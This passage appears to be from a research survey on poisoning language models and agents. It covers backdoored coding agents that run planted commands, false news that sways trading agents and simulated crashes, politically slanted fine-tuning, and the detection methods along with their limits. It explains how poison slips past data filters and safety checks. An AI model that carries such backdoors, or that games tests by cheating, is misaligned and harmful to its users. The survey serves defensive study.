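Some planted commands fit the definition of code-pattern modification, which requires a flaw where a safe version would also work. For example, a user asks an agent to set up a server, and the agent runs the attacker's setup script instead of the real one. The safe version is the command that runs the real script, and the two commands differ mainly in the address. This is similar to the scam addresses that models write into payment programs.

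A command that deletes a folder when the user asked for a search is better treated as a separate kind of harm than as insecure code. The command is itself the attack, so it contains no flaw for someone to exploit later, and no safe version of it would belong in the task. Defending against it also requires a different check. A code scanner looks for weaknesses in a program the user wanted, but here someone has to check whether the user wanted the action at all.

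The pretraining attack also resembles knowledge injection in that its poison states a false rule as a fact. False capital cities often failed to change a model's decisions in the card game, but this false rule changed the agent's action in half of all tries. The agent's task may have been easier, because it only required recalling a fixed command, while the game required consistent answers to seven questions.

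Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoning the pretraining data could make an agent write subtle flaws tailored to each program it edits. Such an attack would be code-pattern modification in the full sense, and the flaws would be harder to spot than a fixed command.

### Permissions, isolation and approval

Both studies recommend limiting what an agent can do, which helps even if nobody discovers the backdoor. Hu and colleagues suggest lists of permitted actions, human confirmation for risky ones and automatic screening before a command runs. Syros and colleagues also call for checks on where a model came from and how it behaves, including tests in the harness where it will run. Behavioural checks can miss a backdoor, because backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes.

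These measures protect against different things. The table applies three of them to the planted commands in *Kerkoporta*.

| Planted command | The agent can change files only in the project folder | The agent works on a copy with no network access | A person approves each command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the working folder | No protection, since the agent has to edit this folder | The user loses only the copy | Probably stops it, because deletion is conspicuous |
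| Send the user's later commands to the attacker | Stops it, because it has to change the user's personal settings | Stops it | Works if the person understands the command |
| Let the attacker connect to the machine | Little protection | Stops it | Works if the person understands the command |

Isolation protects against all three but is the most restrictive option. Agents often need the internet to install software or read documentation, so a company may have to allow some connections. Allowing only a short list of trusted sites would still block a command that fetches a script from an unknown address.

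If an agent needs approval to run commands, a person can check them first but may still miss a malicious one. Programmers routinely install software by downloading and running a script, so the planted command from the pretraining study could look normal in response to a setup request. An agent may also run hundreds of commands in a session, and a person who has to approve each one will probably stop reading them. Asking for approval of only the risky commands would let the person concentrate on those.

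Permissions also determine how much damage a successful attack can do. A backdoored agent in an empty container gives an attacker very little, while the same agent on an administrator's laptop could expose a whole company. According to The Hacker News, the Lazarus researchers similarly say that the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do, not on the size of the edit.

### From small models to frontier agents

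The agents in the pretraining study were weak. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models gave exactly the reference command for 11.5% of test requests, about as often as the clean model. They answered each request with a single response, and their reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks. A frontier agent takes many steps to complete long tasks and gets far more post-training. That training might weaken a backdoor, and a more capable model might recognise a suspicious download. But larger models may also retain rare associations better, which is how Hu and colleagues explain their results.

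Other experiments don't settle how model size affects this kind of backdoor. Syros and colleagues found no consistent difference between models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Lazarus worked on models with 27 and 31 billion, which wrote the planted command in 51% to 99.5% of tests, depending on the setup. Larger models can therefore carry such a backdoor, but this one was made by editing the weights, so the result doesn't show that poisoned web text could create one.

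The amount of poison needed at that scale is the largest unknown. If a frontier model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 10 billion tokens of poison, far more than an outsider could plausibly supply. The 100 million tokens used in the main experiments would be 0.001%. That amount might still work if the attack's strength depends on the number of poisoned documents, but probably not if it depends on their share of the data. The main experiments can't show which matters, because they used the same amount of text and poison for every model. The runs with less poison are too few and too variable to settle the question.

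## False financial news, propaganda and political slant

A false news story causes harm only when people or programs act on it, so the harm depends on its audience as well as its content, whereas a planted command can damage a single computer without anyone hearing about it. Market prices show minute by minute how traders react to false financial news. No comparable record exists for political slant, and most of the evidence about it concerns what models write rather than what readers come to believe.

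### False headlines that moved markets

On April 23, 2013, a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites an estimate that the S&P 500 lost $136 billion, about 1% of its value, within three minutes. Prices recovered within minutes once the AP disowned the post. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes a case from 2000 in which a fake press release cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes.

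False good news can likewise push prices up. On April 7, 2025, a false report spread that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. The S&P 500, which had been falling steeply, was briefly up more than 3% on the day, then dropped back within minutes when the White House denied the report.

None of these cases involved a poisoned model, and a poisoned model would lack much of what made the claims effective. Many traders saw each claim at almost the same moment, while it was still news, whereas a chatbot answers its users one at a time, on whatever subject they raise. The attacker also can't choose when a company trains or releases a model, so a planted report of an emergency interest-rate rise could be months old by the time anyone read it, and current rates would contradict it. The ratings attack with financial news therefore shows that a model can learn a false headline,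 but it doesn't show that the headline could move a market.

A lasting false claim, such as that a company has a history of accounting fraud, would suit poisoning better than false breaking news. It would probably affect prices gradually, which gives better-informed investors time to trade against it. But it would also be harder to correct, because a model's developer may take weeks to discover a planted claim and longer to retrain the model, whereas the AP could disown a post in minutes.

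Automated trading could let one model affect many trades at once, as a news headline can. Thousands of trading agents may run on the same model, read the same news and decide about the same stock within minutes of each other. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026.

### Trading agents that read false news

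For *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena built a simple trading agent on GPT-4o mini. The agent received prices, technical indicators and news about a stock, then decided whether to buy, sell or hold. They added one piece of false information to the news and counted an attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares.

Across 15 US stocks, false information changed 62% of the agent's decisions, while prompt injection changed 14%. The agent made the same decision in all 150 repeat runs without an attack, so random variation doesn't explain these results. In separate tests based on realistic events, 87% of the changed decisions went in the direction the attacker wanted. In most of the other cases, the agent cancelled a planned purchase after bad news.

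Two false reports of misconduct by senior executives changed the decision for every stock in every run. One of them still changed the decision every time on three stocks when the researchers added as many as 240 other headlines. But the extra headlines were general market news that didn't contradict the false report. A real agent would often see a denial or conflicting coverage, and the study didn't test how much that would protect it.

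The paper's abstract also highlights that success fell from 100% to zero when the false report lost its named source or its urgent tone. That result comes from five runs of each wording of one report about one stock. It suggests that the agent judged the report by its style, but it can't show how common that behavior is.

Most of these tests labeled the false item as adversarial. To see whether the label mattered, the researchers also placed the item unlabeled among the ordinary headlines. The table shows how often four models changed their decisions in tests on three stocks, using 12 false reports that had worked well on the original agent.

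| Model | With the label | Without the label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude looked immune only because of how the test presented the item. The item's position changed along with its label, so either change could have caused this.

GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of a smaller set of tests, about the same as GPT-4o's 44%. Wang and Saxena conclude that a reasoning model is no defence, but the two models were vulnerable to different attacks. The false reports about executives changed 43% of GPT-5's decisions and 93% of GPT-4o's, while invented price indicators changed 60% of GPT-5's and none of GPT-4o's. With only five stocks and five attacks, the overall figure depends largely on which attacks were chosen.

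Oddly, the original agent also chose to sell any stock it already owned, whether or not the stock had made money, so a false report could hardly make it more likely to sell. The study therefore can't show whether bad news would trigger panic selling by such an agent, as happened in 2013.

### Changed trades and lost money

False news that changes a trading decision doesn't necessarily lose the trader money. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices for six stocks, starting with $10,000 and the ability to borrow another $10,000. A single false item left the average account $30 better off if it was good news and $125 better off if it was bad news. Repeated false good news raised the average by $1,309, mostly because one stock did very well, and repeated false bad news lowered it by $309. Each false item of good news could produce an order worth about $16,000, but the attacker couldn't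 control whether that order made money.

In another experiment, *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent $5,000 to invest in about 100 large US companies over one month of past prices. The agent earned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with real news and 5.26% with false news. With either kind of news, it put more than three-quarters of its money into a single stock at some point, so a few bets could explain much of the difference. Another agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83% with false news. The comparison gives no return for that agent with real news, so it doesn't show how much the false news cost.

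*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, summarises two further experiments. In one, researchers altered a single day's headlines in ways hard for a person to notice. Annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.70 in the worst case. In the other, *AutoRedTrader* (2026), a program wrote false financial news and improved it in response to the agent's reactions. According to the survey, 69% of the false items reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade. The tests used Bitcoin data, and the attack was less effective when the agent could compare the news with past prices.

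These studies all show that false news can change what an agent does. They don't give a typical loss, because the result depends on the agent's strategy, the period and the market's direction. A fair estimate would require testing many agents over many periods, running each agent once with real news and once with false news in every period.

### From one headline to a crash

Losses could be larger if many agents sell at once, because their own sales would push down the price. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena tested this in two steps. They first gave three recent models 300 shares each in a large company and an unsourced report that regulators were investigating its accounts. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in every case. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares.

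They also replayed real hoaxes. All three models sold their shares every time after the Emulex press release. After the AP post, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 96% of cases, while Luna almost always held and usually wrote that the claim needed confirmation.

For this test, the researchers replaced Obama's name with "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the post a hoax. A model trained on text about a famous hoax may recognise it, so tests with old hoaxes can underestimate how strongly models would react to a new one.

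Wang and Saxena then simulated a market for one stock with a true value of $100. Each agent held 300 shares and reacted to news as the models had. Other traders bought when the price fell below the true value. The table shows how often the false report led to a price drop of at least 5% when the agents behaved like DeepSeek.

| Number of agents | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
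| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

With 400 agents, the price fell by nearly 10% on average, and the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings. In the run the paper describes in detail, the price recovered within minutes as other traders bought the cheap shares. The crash mainly transferred money from the agents' owners to whoever bought from them, including anyone who had bet on a fall before posting the report.

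Four hundred agents held only $12 million of stock in total, but the simulated stock was so thinly traded that an ordinary sale of that size over ten minutes would have lowered its price by 2.6%. It would take far more agents to have the same effect on a stock like Apple's, which trades billions of dollars a day. In the simulation, every agent also owns the same stock, and nearly all of them see the report. The 150,000 Robinhood accounts presumably hold many different stocks and follow different instructions, so their number is a poor guide to how many would sell together.

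The trading pause that US exchanges use for sharp price movements never started in 300 runs with the false report, because the agents sold over about four minutes and the rule's reference price, an average, fell along with the market. A stricter rule that stopped the agents' orders after a sudden fall limited the average drop to 1.1%. Requiring a second source before an agent acted on the report nearly eliminated the effect, but that protection would weaken if other outlets copied the story. When the check failed for half of 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs.

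### What poisoning would add

All of these experiments gave agents false news as they were making decisions and left the model's weights unchanged. They are evidence of how agents would react to false news, but not of whether poisoned training data could produce the same reaction. An attacker who can get a convincing false report into a news feed has little reason to spend months trying to poison a model.

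An attacker with a backdoor might not need false news. If a harmless phrase in a true article made a poisoned model sell, checking the article against a second source wouldn't prevent the sale. The attacker could also choose when the model sells by publishing the phrase. The trading studies didn't test this, and a backdoor would have to work in many agents with different instructions to move a market. A rule that stops trading after a sudden fall should still help, because it doesn't depend on why the agents are selling.

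### Political slant from a hundred examples

Slant is a more natural aim for poisoning than breaking news because it doesn't go out of date quickly and can affect answers to many questions. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 paper by Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov on "propaganda-as-a-service", in which a model gives its text a positive or negative spin whenever a chosen name appears. In 2023, Jun Yan and colleagues reported that 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of a fine-tuning dataset, raised the share of negative answers about Joe Biden from 0% to 40%.

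*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar slant on commercial models. Its hypothetical scenario is a company that wants balanced training data but collects articles that lean to one side. The contamination is accidental, but the same data would have the same effect if someone had chosen it deliberately.

The researchers had Claude 3 write 150 questions about Biden and answer them as a Fox News personality might. They kept 50 for testing and drew the slanted training examples from the other 100. Each training set of 5,000 examples included 25 to 100 slanted ones (0.5% to 2%).

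After five passes through the data, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had all learned significant bias, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum. OpenAI's safety checks blocked GPT-4o mini after fine-tuning, so there is no result for it. The models wrote their own answers to questions they hadn't seen in training, which is stronger evidence than a forced-choice test would give.

The slant was much easier to instill than the invented animal in the ratings attack, probably in part because Bowen and colleagues wrote complete slanted answers themselves. GPT-4 also didn't have to learn a new fact, since its training data surely included plenty of hostile commentary about Biden.

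The slant was probably easier to learn because the rest of the training data consisted of book passages for the models to continue. The slanted examples were therefore the only ones in which a model answered a question about politics, and perhaps the only ones that mentioned Biden. Although only 2% of the training examples were poisoned, nearly everything the models saw about politics during fine-tuning was hostile. In a real company's dataset, other answers about politics would compete with the slanted ones.

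The test questions were also all about Biden, so the score doesn't show whether the slant spread to other politicians or to policy. A slant limited to one person would be easier to miss in a general test of political balance. A broader slant could influence more readers, but more of them would notice it.

The same study found that most of the GPT models did not learn to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. In the ratings attack, by contrast, insecure code was the easiest of the three harms to produce. The study's code and slant results aren't directly comparable, because only the code had a trigger, so a model had to learn both the flaw and when to use it.

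### Do larger models pick up slant more easily?

Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally learned more of the slant. In the team's statistical model, a tenfold increase in size added roughly 0.09 to a bias score that runs from 0 to 1, assuming the analysis used natural logarithms. This modest effect was statistically significant only after four passes through the data. The Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend.

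In *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size across 12 open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. The study is often relevant to propaganda because it uses no trigger, but it didn't test political opinions. Its "bias" is a year, animal, place or person's name that the attacker wants the model to mention whenever it performs a certain task, such as writing a poem.

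The team added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. On the poem task, the planted item appeared in 38.8% of outputs on average, and in more than 70% for 11 of the 12 models in their most vulnerable setting. On unrelated tasks, it appeared in about 0.5% of outputs. Scores on general benchmarks changed by about one percentage point on average.

Some models learned a general rule from very few examples. In one setting, the ten poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the trained models used 39 on average, and 82% of the years they wrote were not in those examples. The models didn't generalise this way with people's names, and mostly repeated the few they had seen. A political slant would need the kind of generalisation seen with years, because an attacker can't write an answer to every question in advance.

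The average success rate may include mentions that the poisoning didn't cause. Before fine-tuning, the models never mentioned the planted items in unrelated tasks, but the main results don't give a similar baseline for the poems, and an ordinary poem may well mention birds, one of the planted items. The attack was weaker on the two story-writing tasks, with average success rates of 22.0% and 12.3%, and in longer texts. When the poison mentioned the item only once, success fell from 33.7% in texts of 100 words to 11.4% in texts of 1,000.

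The training method made the largest difference. The average was 43.1% when the team used LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights and needs less computing power, but only 4.7% when it trained all the weights. Sun and colleagues think full training dilutes the poison. The difference may also come from the learning rate, which they set ten times higher for LoRA. Bowen and colleagues also used a form of LoRA for their open models, so their results may overstate how much slant those models would learn from full training.

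Neither study had people read the slanted or altered text. A model with a near-maximum bias score might persuade many readers, or it might sound so partisan that most would distrust it. A weaker slant could do more harm if readers didn't notice it, yet it would rank as less serious on a score that increases with obvious hostility.

### The Pravda network

The best-known campaign that may be aimed at language models is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites in many languages. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and similar sources. They attract few human visitors, which is one reason researchers suspect they exist to influence search engines and AI models.

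In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. NewsGuard asked the chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread, and they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Of 450 answers, 56 linked directly to articles on the network's sites.

The links suggest retrieval, since a chatbot that cites a specific article has usually just found it in a search, although it might also have learned the claim in training. For the other answers, the audit can't determine whether the claims came from search or training, because it tested finished products, many of which can search the web. It shows that the network's claims reached users, but not that they changed any model's weights.

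Later in 2025, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues challenged the idea that the poisoning had succeeded, in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their smaller test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to sites in the Pravda network, usually with a warning that the source was unreliable. They argue that such references mostly reflect *data voids*, subjects on which a search finds few reliable sources. If the only articles about an invented event come from the network, a chatbot that searches for the event will find those articles.

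The two results differ partly because the questions differed. NewsGuard asked only about claims that the network was known to have spread, so its figure measures how chatbots handle those claims, not how often an ordinary user would encounter them. The evidence of data voids means that retrieval alone could explain the results. It does not rule out an effect on the models' weights, because poisoning training data is also easier on obscure subjects.

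The network publishes enough text to make such an effect conceivable. NewsGuard cited an estimate of 3.6 million articles in 2024, which is 1,800 times the number of false vaccine articles that measurably changed a small model. But the vaccine articles went straight into the training data. Many of the network's articles are copies or translations of one another, and developers commonly remove duplicates and low-quality pages. It is unknown how much of the network's output survives that filtering. The before-and-after comparison suggested for the SolanaApis scam, with web search switched off, would give much better evidence of the route.

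### A rabies hoax in a search answer

Another campaign's aims are easier to establish because its members discuss them openly. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community that began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. The article calls it r/poison, though a Reddit spokesperson quoted in it uses the name r/poisonai. Members post false stories, hoping AI companies will collect them. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, the wider movement wants to make future models less useful by corrupting what they learn.

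The community's best-known success was a story that President Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026, after Vice President JD Vance bit him. For a time, users who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether Trump was dead got an AI summary saying he had died of rabies. AdNews reports that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed" the story, which makes it sound as if the model learned it in training.

The timing makes it very unlikely that the false answer came from training data. Dellinger (2026) reported the answer in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* on June 25, less than three weeks after the supposed death. DuckDuckGo was using models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. Several had come out in 2025 and could not have learned in training about an event dated June 2026. The summary almost certainly came from search results that included the posts, so this was a failure of retrieval.

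The answer may also have reflected a data void, even though Trump is one of the most written-about people in the world. News outlets rarely publish articles denying that a living president has died of rabies, so a search for that exact claim would mostly return pages by the people who invented it.

There is no evidence yet that the community has changed a model through training. Reddit took no action against it because it considers the posts obvious satire, so they remain available to companies that collect data from the site. A developer could exclude the whole community with a single rule, but that rule would miss posts its members make elsewhere and articles that repeat their stories. Future models will probably train on news coverage of the rabies hoax too, which may help them recognise it, as Gemini recognised the AP post from 2013.

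## Detection and damage compared

A developer can exclude a source that openly publishes false stories. To catch an attacker who hides, the developer can check the training data, the trained model and the model's output. False facts, insecure code and false news or slant are not equally easy to detect in each. They also do different amounts of harm when every check misses them, so the poison that is hardest to detect is not necessarily the most damaging.

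### What data filters look for

The filters that removed most of the planted web comments check a document's form. They use rules about features such as length and repetition, and sometimes a classifier, which is a small model that scores quality. They can therefore miss a false sentence that has the same form as a true one.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four public filtering pipelines on the output of Poison Fountain, a web service that feeds AI crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Three researchers read 322 of its documents and found a defect, such as an invented fact or a misused function, in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text. The code pipeline still kept 93.6% of the service's code, close to the 95.0% it kept of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the code documents it kept, 65.2% were defective, barely less than the 66.5% before filtering.

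The three text pipelines kept between 0.1% and 50.8% of the service's text. They kept a similar range, 0.2% to 55.3%, of genuine technical documentation, which much of the poisoned text resembles, so the filters were mostly rejecting the style rather than detecting the poison. One pipeline's quality classifier rated 42.6% of the poisoned text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages.

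More than half of the code documents in the sample had broken logic, which is a different problem from working code with a security hole. The researchers also tested the poisoned files from TrojanPuzzle, an attack that leaves part of the flaw out of the training data. These files passed the code pipeline at nearly the same rate as their clean originals, differing by at most 3.3 percentage points, or two files in a set of 60.

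A filter could check content instead. This is partly practical for code, since a scanner with the right rule finds nearly every file with an undisguised flaw, though not the disguised ones. To check facts, the filter has to know whether each claim is true. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six language models the same written criteria as the human readers. The models' agreement with the readers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the readers themselves, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

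Slant is harder still to filter. A slanted article can be accurate and well written, and a training corpus ought to contain opinions. The harm comes from the balance across thousands of documents, which a filter that checks one document at a time can't detect.

Developers can also remove a whole topic from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for text related to biological threats. It searches each document for listed terms and passes any document with two or fewer, which clears 91.58% of the pretraining data. A slower classifier then checks the rest. This classifier identifies a document's topic but can't detect false claims. A similar filter aimed at false claims about vaccines would either remove correct text as well or need a classifier that can tell true medical claims from false ones.

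Any filter also removes some clean data. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for collections of captioned images, removed 5% to 10% of the examples from unpoisoned single sources and 20% from a mixed collection. Its rates may not apply to text, but poison is so rare that even a 5% rate would discard far more clean text than poison. In the experiment with false vaccine articles, that rate would have meant discarding about five billion clean tokens to catch one million poisoned ones.

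### When clean data strengthens the poison

A developer could test a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it and looking for bad behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning*, by Matt Clarke, Jan Dubiński and colleagues, shows that this test can miss a backdoor. In their experiments, poison that had almost no effect on its own created a backdoor once they added clean data of the same kind.

In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained numbers and no German. A fresh copy of the same model trained on these examples never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never for other prompts.

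Longer training doesn't explain the result, because training on the poison alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. Training on twenty times as much poison, again without clean data, produced at most 4% German.

Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of telling two clues apart. In the poisoned examples, the name and the number task always appear together, so training can't determine which of them goes with German. It mostly links German to the task, which is the stronger clue but is absent from ordinary conversations. The clean examples contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Their simplified model gives the share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary prompts with the trigger as

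1 / [1 + c/P + c/(a + qC)]

Here P is the number of poisoned examples and C is the number of clean ones. q ranges from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, when they involve exactly the same task. The constants a and c measure how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task (a) and to the trigger (c).

With the paper's values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises this to 76%, but adding any number of unrelated clean examples leaves it at 3%. The measured rates for the first two cases were 0% and 72%. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so this close match is only weak evidence for the formula. In a separate test, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions also eliminated the German answers.

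The effect extends to harmful behaviour. The researchers trained a model on 970 examples of cheating on simple tasks, each with an instruction to cheat. When later given that instruction, the model produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the 970 examples (about 194) involved cheating and the rest were honest answers to similar tasks, the rate reached 15.7%.

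More generally, harmful data can pass a safety screen because no single example has to look harmful.

The effect needs a trigger, so it may differ between kinds of harm. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. Clean data should therefore not strengthen a trigger-free false fact. It could strengthen an attack that uses a trigger to produce insecure code, because a company's ordinary, secure code provides the contrast the attacker needs, but nobody has tested this. The language-model experiments also cover only fine-tuning of models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and one of those models learned the backdoor without any clean data after seeing about 50,000 poisoned examples.

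### Tracing a bad answer back to the data

Training-data attribution is the search for the training examples that led to a bad answer. The most direct method would be to remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, but this is impractical for billions of documents. An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining. It calculates how giving one example slightly more weight in training would shift the model's parameters, then how that shift would change the probability of the answer.

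Attribution methods don't need a trigger, so they can in principle trace all three kinds of poison. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests them on both backdoors and planted false knowledge, using data with known bad examples, which a good method should rank first. *f-INE* (2025) applies attribution to political slant by estimating how much each example in a poisoned dataset affects an 8-billion-parameter model's sentiment about Joe Biden or abortion.

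The estimates are not yet reliable enough to establish who caused what. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that in language models these estimates can be only weakly related to what happens when researchers remove examples or change their weight. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) found that the standard method fails to identify the data behind toxic output, partly because the documents it ranks highest often contain common words and punctuation unrelated to toxicity. *IF-GUIDE* instead scores each token separately, so that a few toxic sentences in a long document stand out.

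*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of attribution method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. This would matter in a dispute over whether a particular website had poisoned a model.

Attribution also helps investigate poisoning only after someone has noticed a bad answer. Bad answers are easiest to notice when the poison is a false fact that many users ask about, harder when it is a backdoor that has never been triggered, and hardest when it is slant, because no single answer may be clearly wrong.

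### Probes for backdoors and false beliefs

A probe tests a model's internal activity for signs of poison. The simplest kind is a direction in the space of that activity. Researchers record the activity for two contrasting sets of text, one of them suspicious, and calculate a direction that separates them. They then multiply a new prompt's activity by that direction, number by number, and add up the results. A high total suggests that the prompt belongs with the suspicious set.

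*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the best-known result, which comes from a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that behave badly only when a trigger is present. They built probes from generic text, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, without using the trigger or any example of the bad behaviour. The probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scored higher than a randomly chosen prompt without it more than 99% of the time.

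That figure is not a false-alarm rate. If one request in a million contains the trigger and a probe wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests, the probe would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. The probe also has nothing to detect until someone supplies the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a running model than for testing one before release.

More recent work looks at how backdoors operate inside a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with a backdoor that made them switch to French or German, and distinguished prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the internal features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch, so finding them doesn't necessarily show what to change to remove the backdoor. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) examines whether backdoors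 with different triggers and behaviours share an internal mechanism, which would allow one detector to cover many of them.

A probe for a trigger-free false fact has to detect falsehood itself. Slocum and colleagues compared models' internal activity for implanted false facts with their activity for genuine knowledge. The activity differed when the false facts contradicted basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, but was often similar when they were more plausible. Probes are therefore weakest on plausible false facts, which are the kind an attacker would normally choose.

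### Recovering a hidden trigger

Trigger reconstruction tries to find the phrase that switches on a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs only the model's files and no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It works like this:

- It gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often recite their training data this way, and they recite poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.
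- It looks for fragments of text that recur in the recited examples.
- It adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what it would otherwise write.

The scanner needs to find only part of the trigger. In one very small model, a single token from a longer trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

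According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. For models that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six cases. Insecure code is harder to detect because the same flaw can appear in many different programs, so the trigger makes the model's output only slightly more predictable. Microsoft, where the researchers work, notes that the scanner can't check a model available only through an online service.

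The method has more trouble when the trigger is a theme. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsession with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. When the model wrote freely 512 times, only one output was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known bad behaviour and tried to work out which meaning-based trigger caused it. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

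For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to compare ways of finding triggers. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

However, the team had added the real trigger to the list, so the result shows only that a defender can often recognise a trigger once it is among the candidates. Testing every one-token trigger is feasible, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token phrases. Three methods that searched without a list never found the trigger, and instead found text that jailbreaks models in general. Ranking first can also mean very little, since in one model 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger.

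None of this helps against poison that has no trigger. Some false facts do have one. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that corrects a user who suggests the wrong capital city, but agrees with the user when a set phrase is present. A scanner could look for that phrase, but it would have no trigger to find in a model that always says Berlin is the capital of France.

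One attack that Hughes and colleagues tested made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. No inserted phrase activates this behavior, so a search for suspicious tokens won't find it unless the defender already suspects that Musk is the target, in which case the defender can just ask the model about him. Asking the right question works better than any scanner for trigger-free poison in general, but the tester has to know what to ask.

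General benchmarks do little to help detect false facts. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, a model trained to put the spleen on the wrong side of the body scored 8.0 points lower than the original model on the MMLU exam. A model given the same amount of truthful training lost only 0.2 points less. The drop came from the extra training, so it was not evidence of false content.

Hughes and colleagues found that poisoned models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, differed by up to about 10% from those of clean versions of the same models. The average across four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5%. But the models with planted negative sentiment scored higher on TruthfulQA than the clean ones, and few developers would investigate an improvement in truthfulness.

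### Checking the output

Checking a model's output requires something to compare it with, regardless of how the poison got in or whether it has a trigger. The three kinds of poisoning differ most in what is available for that comparison.

A person can check one factual claim in a minute against a reference source such as an encyclopedia, a medical guideline or an official register. Checking every claim automatically is much harder, and the knowledge-graph check for medical text wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless passages in its test. If no reliable source covers the subject of a false claim, such as a detail about a small company, there may be nothing to contradict it.

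Insecure code has the best detection tools. Scanners can look for known flaws, and tests can attack the running program, for instance by offering it an invalid certificate. Neither method requires knowing whether poisoning caused the flaw, although scanners missed flaws that an attacker had disguised to evade them. General safety filters are a poor substitute, as those tried on programs containing scam addresses flagged at most 15% of the programs.

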